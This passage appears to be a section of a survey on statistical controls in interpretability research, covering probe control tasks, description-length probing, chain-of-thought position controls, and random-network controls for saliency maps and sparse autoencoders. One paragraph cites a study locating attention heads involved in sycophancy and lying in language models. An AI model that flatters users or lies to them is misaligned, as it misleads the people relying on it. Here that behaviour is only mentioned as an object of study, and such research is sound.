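Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, warn that people often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers test 100 claims about a model, 10 of which are true, and their test detects half of the true ones. At a threshold of 0.05, they should expect 5 correct findings and 4.5 false ones, so nearly half of their significant findings would be wrong.

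Correctly rejecting a null hypothesis can still show very little. If the null cases are randomly initialised networks, the null hypothesis is that the trained network is one more random draw, which few people would have believed anyway. Rejecting it shows only that training changed the statistic. Training also changes the size of the activations and how strongly common words dominate them, and either change could make sentiment easier for a probe to read without the network computing or using sentiment.

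Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, because the test may have had too little power. Researchers can check a test's power with a positive control, such as a planted signal of known strength. Gröger and colleagues did this in simulations with 200 shuffles. Their detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger, while the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%. Even a powerful test only compares the result with one null. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested BERT, some layers carried information about parts of speech but did not beat random networks, since the input words already carry much of that information.

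The choice of null is an assumption, and a poor choice can make a test useless. One null on the same paper's list applies a random rotation to the activations. This suits a claim about single neurons, because the rotation mixes them together, but it is useless for a standard linear probe, because a probe with weights rotated to match gets the same score as before.

A null can also be too easy to beat. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads by their importance for sycophancy and for lying, then counted the heads near the top of both lists. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, an open model with 208 heads, the two lists of 15 shared 13 heads, where random lists would share about one. But if a few layers contain most of the important heads for any task, the lists would overlap more than random ones even without a shared mechanism. A stricter test therefore shuffled heads only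 within their own layer. The real overlap was still larger than in any of the 10,000 shuffles, in each of the eight models tested this way. Layer position therefore can't fully explain the overlap, but some heads may matter for almost every task. Testing for that would require a different null, such as the overlap between either list and the top heads for unrelated tasks.

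## Experiments that randomise the labels: control tasks for probes

A probe can raise its score on held-out sentences by memorising the labels of words such as "river". Shuffling the labels over individual examples cannot show how large this gain is, because "river" then no longer has the same label each time it occurs, and the probe has no consistent pairing to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control in which each word has a consistent label, but the labels do not reflect grammar.

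### Building a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe predicts a tag such as noun or verb for each word in a sentence. The Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus, uses 45 tags. Building the control task takes four steps:

1. List the word types in the corpus. A word type is a distinct word, such as "run", however often it occurs.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, so that each tag comes up about as often as it does in the real data.
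3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, in both the training and the test sentences.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

If "run" is randomly assigned the tag "adverb", it is an adverb in both "they run daily" and "a long run", so the grammar of the sentence doesn't help predict the tag. To predict it reliably, the probe must identify the word "run" from the activation and have memorised its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training. Its highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of test words that occurred in training, plus the share it tags correctly by guessing.

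*Selectivity* compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Low selectivity means that the probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its success with the real tags is weak evidence about how the network represents grammar. The probe could have memorised the real tags, but low selectivity does not prove that it did.

### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

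Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. It starts with one vector per word that does not depend on the rest of the sentence, and two layers then add context. The table gives accuracy on held-out sentences in per cent and selectivity in points. The control accuracies for the second layer are the task accuracies minus selectivity.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
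|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Second | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first layer, the large probe with a hidden layer beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so using a linear probe doesn't prevent it from learning arbitrary labels.

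Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. For a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

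The control also works for relations between words. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must find the word that a given word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject depends on. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but an accuracy of only 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a less selective probe may be the right choice here, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

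Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang argue that the difference could instead come from word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech and may be easier to read from the first layer, since that layer is closer to the original word vectors. The linear probe's accuracy is 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first for the real tags, and 6.0 points lower for the random tags. The second layer is therefore more selective only because the probe does worse on the random tags. This fits their explanation, but it isn't direct evidence that the second layer represents grammar better.

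### Plain shuffles that go by the same name

Later papers often use "control task" for any probe trained on randomised labels, even if the labels were simply shuffled. For example, in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on the representations of pairs of countries to predict whether the two countries share a border. As a control, they shuffled the labels across the dataset ten times and averaged the results. Across six models, accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 with shuffled labels and between 0.81 and 0.87 with the real labels.

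A plain shuffle leaves any probe at chance on new items, so the "selectivity" of 0.30 to 0.37 in this study is accuracy above chance. It shows that the result was not luck, but unlike Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, it does not measure memorisation. Memorisation is possible here because Liétard and colleagues split the data at random, so the same country could appear in both training and test pairs. A probe could then do better than chance by learning which countries have many neighbours. A stricter control would keep each country's number of neighbours but change which countries are its neighbours.

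The same study probed for the coordinates of cities and countries, and reported how much lower the error was than in the shuffled control. The reduction was as high as 67%, for city coordinates from Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Yet the average error across the models was still about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so a probe can beat a shuffled control by a wide margin and still be very inaccurate.

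### The objection that memorising is part of language

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but reject control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. In a control task it always has the same tag, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. A lookup table that returns each word's tag from training, and the most common tag for new words, solves the task as well as anything can. They also ask why a researcher should prefer probes that are bad at memorising, when learning words is a large part of learning a language.

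Their alternative starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss on new data, measured in bits, is an upper bound on it, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, rather than choose one for its selectivity.

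To put the estimate in context they use a *control function*, c, which replaces each activation with something less informative computed from it. Their control functions discard the sentence and keep only the word. The *gain* is the information that this step loses:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. One control function replaced each activation with the word's fastText vector, a fixed vector learned from a large body of text. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and the probe on fastText left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages and never above 9%, so most of what the probes could extract about parts of speech was available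 from the words alone. For labelling grammatical relations, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, with a maximum of 12% in English.

The estimated gains depend on how easily a probe can learn from each representation as well as on how much information the representation contains. Six of the estimates were negative, although the true gain is never below zero, because a function of an activation cannot contain more information than the activation does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to probes that had too little data to extract everything. The second control function gave each word an arbitrary code with no built-in similarity to other words. This code identifies the word exactly, so it contains at least as much information as the fastText vector, but it left 0.64 bits of uncertainty in English, compared with 0.39 for fastText, presumably because the probe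 could not generalise from common words to rare ones.

Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if BERT assigns different activations to different sentences, which is almost certain, then its activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. This undermines mutual information as a goal, because a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT. By the same argument, a random network with distinct activations for every sentence would do as well as a trained one. Researchers usually want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues leave a rigorous definition of that to future work.

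Their complaint that control tasks don't resemble language is weaker than it looks. Hewitt and Liang use the task to measure how well a probe memorises words, and a task that a lookup table can solve suits that purpose. The case against choosing probes by maximum selectivity is stronger, because the most selective probe may miss information that is there, as the bilinear probe apparently did. The two methods may also differ less than the argument suggests. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that Zhu and Rudzicz found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and experiment.

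### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe can learn, since no network could have picked up random tags in training. If control accuracy measures only the probe, it should stay about the same when the network changes. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 and a copy with its weights randomly reset.

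They compared a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and their own method, prompting, which trains a short sequence of vectors to insert before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. On the random network, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the hidden-layer probe, and from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting. Always giving the most common tag would have scored 6.6%.

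In a control task, the probe must recognise each word from its activation and memorise the tag assigned to that word. How easily it can recognise the word depends on the network, but randomising the network does not always make this harder. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers on top of the trained word vectors. Their results work out to a control accuracy of 75.7% for the linear probe, higher than on either trained layer. Li and colleagues randomised the whole network and trained every probe for only one pass through the data, so their low scores may show that words are slower to learn from a random network, not that the information is missing.

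Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Across layers or models, higher selectivity can mean either that grammar is easier to read or that words are harder to recognise. Even comparisons of methods can mislead. On the trained GPT-2, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the larger probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But on the random network, prompting learned the least about the real tags, with an accuracy of 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag. The larger probe reached 47.9%.

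### Description length: counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Hewitt and Liang could separate the real task from the control only by restricting the probe or its training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead include the difficulty of learning the labels in the score. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A confident, correct probe makes the message short, but the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the message length must also account for the probe.

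The *online code* handles this by sending the labels in blocks. For K possible labels and n examples, with blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations),

where p_i is a probe trained on the first t_i examples. The sender transmits the first block with no probe at all. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

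An invented example shows how description length differs from accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels, split into blocks that end at 100, 500 and 1,000. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 bits. One probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 examples, so the other 900 labels take 0.152 bits each and the total is about 237 bits. A second probe still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 500, so its total is 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the second needs far more data, as a probe does when it has to memorise words one by one.

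The *variational code* counts the size of the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)].

Here x_i is an activation, y_i is its label and θ is the probe's weights. α is a distribution over the weights fixed before training, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the probe, which grows as β moves away from α. The second is the expected code length for the labels given the probe.

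Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table shows the online code length in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is the word vectors without context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
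| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a vector that identifies the word is enough for the control task but not enough to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The code for the random tags is still much longer, since the probe needs more data to learn them. The variational code gave similar results and also removed units that the probe did not need. At layer 1, the two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

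Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, probes were more accurate on the control task for eight of the ten probe sizes, but the control task's code was longer for all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

These results don't settle which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. The code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1, but selectivity is higher at layer 2, and so is the ratio of the random tags' code length to the real tags' (about 6.2, against 5.4 at layer 1). Description length also needs a control. Sending the tags with no probe would take roughly 5 million bits, and even the random tags at layer 2 compress to about a seventh of that, which a researcher who looked only at the compression might take for evidence of structure.

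### Controls for position in a chain of thought

Researchers still use the word-level control task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) devote a subsection of their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to it. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for part-of-speech data in six African languages, and their probes had positive selectivity at every layer in every language except Igbo. They could not use a control task for news topics because each label belongs to a whole text, and texts rarely repeat, so giving each text a fixed random label amounts to shuffling the labels. Named entities were also difficult because a name can span several words. For both tasks, Aduah and Meyer compared the models with untrained networks instead.

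In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the control task to data whose repeating unit is position. They took activations from chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and inserted them one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. An activation was labelled "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict this label for 25 tasks in each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested them on held-out questions.

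The probes' average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recovering activation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Position could also explain these scores, because activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could estimate an activation's position in the chain and predict the usual success rate there.

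Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls:

- The *origin control* gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label, so that success is about as common overall as in the real data. It is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. It removes the real link between position and success, and measures how well the probe can recognise positions and memorise a label for each.
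- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. It removes everything except the real link between position and success.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
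| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position figures, 0.284 and 0.263, are the most relevant to the claim. Position alone gets the probe to about 0.55 or 0.53, so it explains only a small part of the real score. In the origin control, each position has a single label, so a probe that could read positions perfectly would score 1. With the real success rates, position would tell the same probe much less about the label. The lower selectivity against the origin control therefore does not mean that position explains more of the real score.

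Selectivity within positions was positive for all 50 probes, but sometimes too small to be convincing. For Qwen on a task about judging causes, the AUROC was 0.524 and the selectivity was 0.042, less than the AUROC's standard deviation of 0.053 across test folds. Mehrafarin and Konstas also used the control when they tested each probe on the other tasks. Control probes trained on one task scored only 0.518 and 0.507 on average on the others, so position explains almost none of the transfer. The origin control cannot test this, because one task's arbitrary labels are unrelated to another's.

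Two features of the design may favour the real probes. First, the control probes reused the penalty on large weights that worked best for the real labels. This is right for measuring how much that probe can memorise, but it puts the control probes at a disadvantage in a test against chance. Second, the within-position shuffle mixes labels across questions. If some kinds of question are easier to recover than others, a probe that recognises the kind of question will beat this control without detecting anything specific to the individual activation. Shuffling the labels within each chain would test for that, since every question would keep its success rate.

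### Choosing the level at which to shuffle

The choice of control depends on what the probe could use instead of the claimed property. A researcher can start by listing everything that appears in both the training and test data, such as words, positions, documents or speakers. Each of these can be controlled for in two ways. Assigning a fixed random label to each word or position measures how well the probe can memorise those labels. Shuffling the real labels within each word or position measures how much of the score can be explained by how often each label occurs there.

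| Level | Control | What the control keeps | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Shuffle the labels over all examples | The overall label frequencies | The examples are independent, and the concern is luck or a search over layers |
| Word | Give each word type one random label | One consistent label per word | The probe may be memorising words |
| Word | Shuffle the real labels among occurrences of the same word | Each word's label frequencies | The claim is that the network uses context |
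| Position | Give each position one random label | One consistent label per position | The probe may be memorising positions |
| Position | Shuffle the real labels within each position | Each position's label frequencies | The label is more common at some positions than others |
| Document | Exchange labels between whole documents | The grouping of examples | Every example in a document has the same label |
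| Document | Shuffle the real labels within each document | Each document's label frequencies | Labels vary within documents, and topic or style may predict them |

Shuffling labels within words measures much the same thing as Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, namely what context adds to the word. But if "the" is always a determiner, shuffling the labels among its occurrences changes nothing, so the control score stays high and the comparison depends entirely on ambiguous words. The same happens at positions that only one or two chains are long enough to reach. It therefore helps to count how many labels the shuffle changes.

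A shuffle sometimes has to preserve more than one kind of structure in the labels. Suppose a researcher probes every word of 300 answers from a language model to predict whether the answer is wrong. All the words in an answer share its label, so the shuffle should exchange labels between whole answers. If wrong answers tend to be longer, late positions will mostly belong to wrong answers, and a probe could score well by detecting position. Shuffling labels among words at the same position would preserve the link between label and position, but it would give words from the same answer different labels. Exchanging labels only between answers of about the same length keeps one label per answer and most of the link with position.

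## Experiments that randomise the network: untrained models as controls

Random labels leave the network unchanged, so they cannot show whether a score depends on what the network learned in training. To test this, a researcher can keep the data and labels but replace some or all of the network's weights with random ones. This untrained-model control became widely known through a test of saliency maps, also called attribution maps, which score each pixel of an image by its importance.

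### Saliency maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map cannot help debug a network if it looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned. They tested this on Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. In the cascading version, they randomised the top layer, then the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. After each step they compared the new map with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time while the other layers kept their learned weights.

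The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because they gave very different maps once the weights were random. The plain gradient measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM builds a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, failed because it gave almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, failed in the same way.

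For methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the verdict depended on how the maps were compared. If the comparison ignored the sign of each pixel's score, the maps stayed similar after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture. If it kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The score of pixel i is

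x_i × g_i,

where x_i is the pixel's value and g_i is the gradient. In the digit images the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise. Random weights scramble the signs but leave the outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also explain why untrained convolutional networks can produce convincing maps. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes where the image changes, so the map acts as an edge detector even when the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Since objects have edges, a viewer can easily mistake such a picture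 for an explanation of the network's decision.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and measures how quickly the maps change as more layers are randomised.

### What each version of the control keeps

"Random network" can mean several things, and each version removes something different.

| Version | What stays the same | What a difference from the control suggests |
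|---|---|---|
| All weights drawn afresh, as at the start of training | The architecture, the inputs, and one consistent vector per token | Training changed the score |
| All weights replaced by noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | The above, plus the scale of each weight matrix | The score depends on more than the scale of the weights |
| Embeddings (the initial word vectors) kept, other weights random | What training stored in the word vectors | The trained layers matter, and not only the word vectors |
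| One block reset | Every other trained weight | The score depends on that block |
| Activations randomly rotated | All distances and angles between activations | The score depends on individual neurons |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training changed the score |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends most of these controls but reports experiments only with fully random networks and with random blocks on top of trained embeddings. None of the controls requires training a new language model, and resetting a block or rotating the activations takes at most one extra pass through the network.

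Resetting a block can mislead if the researcher measures activations several blocks later. The blocks in between then receive inputs unlike those they received in training, and may damage information that never came from the reset block. Measuring directly after the reset block avoids this. But each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a score that stays high after the reset may only mean that an earlier block had already supplied the information.

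### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised copies, using the Monte Carlo test described earlier.

The first experiment again tests for sentiment in IMDb film reviews, this time with the trained BERT. For each layer, the paper averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. The probes beat random guessing by a large margin at every layer, but at no layer was their performance statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the fully random copies. With 100 copies and a significance threshold of 0.05, at least five copies must have matched or beaten the trained network at each layer.

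Averaging helps to explain why the random copies do so well. Suppose that E is a table with one random vector per word, c counts how often each word occurs in a sentence, and n is the sentence's length. Ignoring word position, the average vector before the first layer is Eᵀc / n, and a linear probe with weights w computes

w · (Eᵀc / n) = (Ew) · c / n.

This is a weighted word count, with one weight per word in Ew. The probe can therefore learn sentiment from the words alone, even through random layers, as the earlier demonstration on a random BERT showed.

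The result is not good evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the random copies grew clearly in the later layers, though it never reached statistical significance. The test may also have had little power. Each probe fit 768 weights to only about 900 training sentences, which makes overfitting likely without a strong penalty on large weights.

The second experiment used part-of-speech tags for individual words in 500 sentences from a standard annotated corpus. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. The effects were large compared with a baseline that always gives the most common tag, but much smaller compared with the random networks, and only the middle layers were significantly better than those networks.

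The third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and a dataset of place names. A linear regression predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of its name. The 100 control networks kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in all the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than random guessing. This is plausible, since fragments such as "-ville" or "-grad" are clues to where a place is. In the control networks, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better in the final layers, where the difference reached about 25 standard deviations.

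If the only baseline had been random guessing, the embeddings alone would have seemed to show that the model contains a map of the world. The control shows that much of this result needs no computation by the transformer blocks, and that the trained blocks do contribute something. But it overstates their contribution, because the random blocks lose information that the embeddings contain. If the trained model's final R² were 0.50 (an invented figure), it would be 0.12 above the control but only 0.05 above the embeddings. The other 0.07 would come from the information lost in the random blocks.

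### SAE features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the residual stream at many layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text for each SAE. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time.

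They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model whose weights were all random, but with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same kind of random model with the trained embeddings kept
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of every token a fresh random vector, so that the model could not tell which words it was reading.

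An SAE has too many features for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model explain and score them. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B passages that strongly activated it and had the model write a short explanation. They then tested the explanation in two ways. In "fuzzing", the same model used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in a passage. In "detection", it had to pick out the passages that activated the feature. Both tests are scored by AUROC, so an unhelpful explanation scores 0.5.

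For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The usual measures of SAE reconstruction, the share of variance explained and the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, also did not reliably separate trained from random models. The models with matched weight scales resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did. Using only the step-0 model as a control would therefore have shown a larger gap, probably caused in part by the size of the weights.

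"Loss recovered", a common SAE metric, can't be used to compare a trained model with a random one. It measures how well a language model still predicts text after the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. A random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE, so there is no performance to recover.

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the study with ten times as much training data, with five random seeds on the smallest model, and with different SAE sizes, and found similar patterns. Random versions of the smallest models had relatively low explanation scores, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who could use these scores to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

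The explanation scores were also insensitive to some faults in the SAE itself. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many features as the activations have dimensions, and only four features active at a time, reconstructed the activations much worse but got similar explanation scores. Severe undertraining did lower the scores, especially in later layers, so the scores carry some information.

### Features for words and features for meanings

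Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t.

A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits.

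In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, because many features responded to just one or two tokens. One feature of the step-0 model was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A language model can easily explain such a feature, which is enough for a high score. One feature of the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority", and its strongest examples were all names of economic development bodies.

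The noise control had the highest entropy of all, and its features responded to scattered tokens that no explanation could predict. High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of learning. Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with a high explanation score, and an average over all features hides them. Even this combination is an imperfect test for abstract features, because a punctuation feature would also respond to several tokens and be easy to explain.

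Why should the activations of a random network suit an SAE in the first place? Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already has the structure that SAEs look for. Suppose that an activation is a combination of a few active features,

x = Dz + e,

where the columns of D are the feature directions, z is mostly zeros and e is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + We,

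which has the same form and the same active features, now along different directions. Random weights therefore preserve the sparse structure.

Random networks may create some of the sparse structure that SAEs find, as well as preserving structure already in their inputs. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on its outputs. Inputs built from sparse features differed greatly from inputs of pure Gaussian noise, but their outputs were only slightly easier to reconstruct sparsely. Heap and colleagues did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

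*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in Pythia-70M's activations before and after the model was trained. The paper attributes this to regularities in how often tokens occur, which show up in both sets of activations.

### Metrics that do separate the two

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a follow-up to this work that compares SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same layer at step 0, before any training of the model.

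| Metric | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanations | A language model explains each feature and then predicts which passages activate it | Slightly higher for the trained model |
| Sparse probing | A probe predicts a label, such as a text's topic, from only a few features | Much higher for the trained model |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few features should make a biased classifier less biased | Much higher for the trained model |
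| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting the features for one class should harm only the probe for that class | Higher for the random model |

In the test for spurious correlations, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It picks up gender as well as profession. The researchers then delete the SAE features most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

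(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before),

where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible figure is 90%, the score is 0.5. An SAE can score well only if it has separate features for gender and profession, which is closer to what researchers want from an SAE than features that are easy to explain.

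Part of the gap between the two models comes from their activations rather than from the SAEs. Probes on the residual stream, with no SAE, reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. A fairer measure of an SAE's contribution is its gain over probes on the raw activations of the same network. By this measure, the SAEs from the random model did no better than the direct probes, and sometimes did worse.

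*SAEBench* advises against reading the reversed result for targeted perturbation as evidence in the random model's favour. That metric measures changes in probe accuracy, and the random model's probes start from a lower accuracy. The tests were also designed to compare SAEs on a single model, and this follow-up covers only one layer of one model.

Reproducibility might also help distinguish trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and checks which features reappear. Although SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still get high detection scores, their features were not reproducible across seeds. This check needs no labels and no language model as a judge. But SAEs on the trained GPT-2 also have unstable features, so a feature that fails to reappear is not necessarily an artefact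 of random weights.

### What an equal score means

The main objection to untrained-model controls is that a random network preserves much of the structure in its input, and its architecture adds more. Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier work in which a randomly initialised network, fitted to a single image, could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts with no other training data. Equal scores for the trained and random networks, as with parts of speech in some of BERT's layers, do not show that the trained network lacks a property, because the random network may have it too. Heap and colleagues similarly accept that an SAE on a random transformer may faithfully describe the simple things that the transformer does.

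*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point but argues that the relevant quantity is the *increment*, the trained model's score minus the control's score. Sentiment can be read from this layer in both networks, which may be enough for someone who only wants to build a sentiment detector. But a score that both networks share cannot support the claim that training led the network to represent sentiment, because that claim is about the difference between them. The same applies to the circuits and alignments that researchers have found in random networks.

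The increment is a better measure than the raw score, but if the words alone give 95% accuracy, the increment cannot exceed 5 points, however much the network has learned. Garg's method of reading a score between a floor and a ceiling shows how much room for improvement there was. The increment also depends on which network serves as the control, as the geography experiment showed.

An increment of zero can also hide a difference in how the two networks reach the same score. A random network might reach 80% on film reviews because its activations identify individual words. A trained network might have discarded some of that detail and reached 80% by representing whether the writer liked the film. The paper suggests testing a property that a linear probe cannot read from the tokens. For sentiment, a researcher could use pairs such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", which have identical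 word counts, so the random network loses its main source of information. A trained network that represents the writer's opinion should keep most of its score.

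## Controls for reading activations as words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

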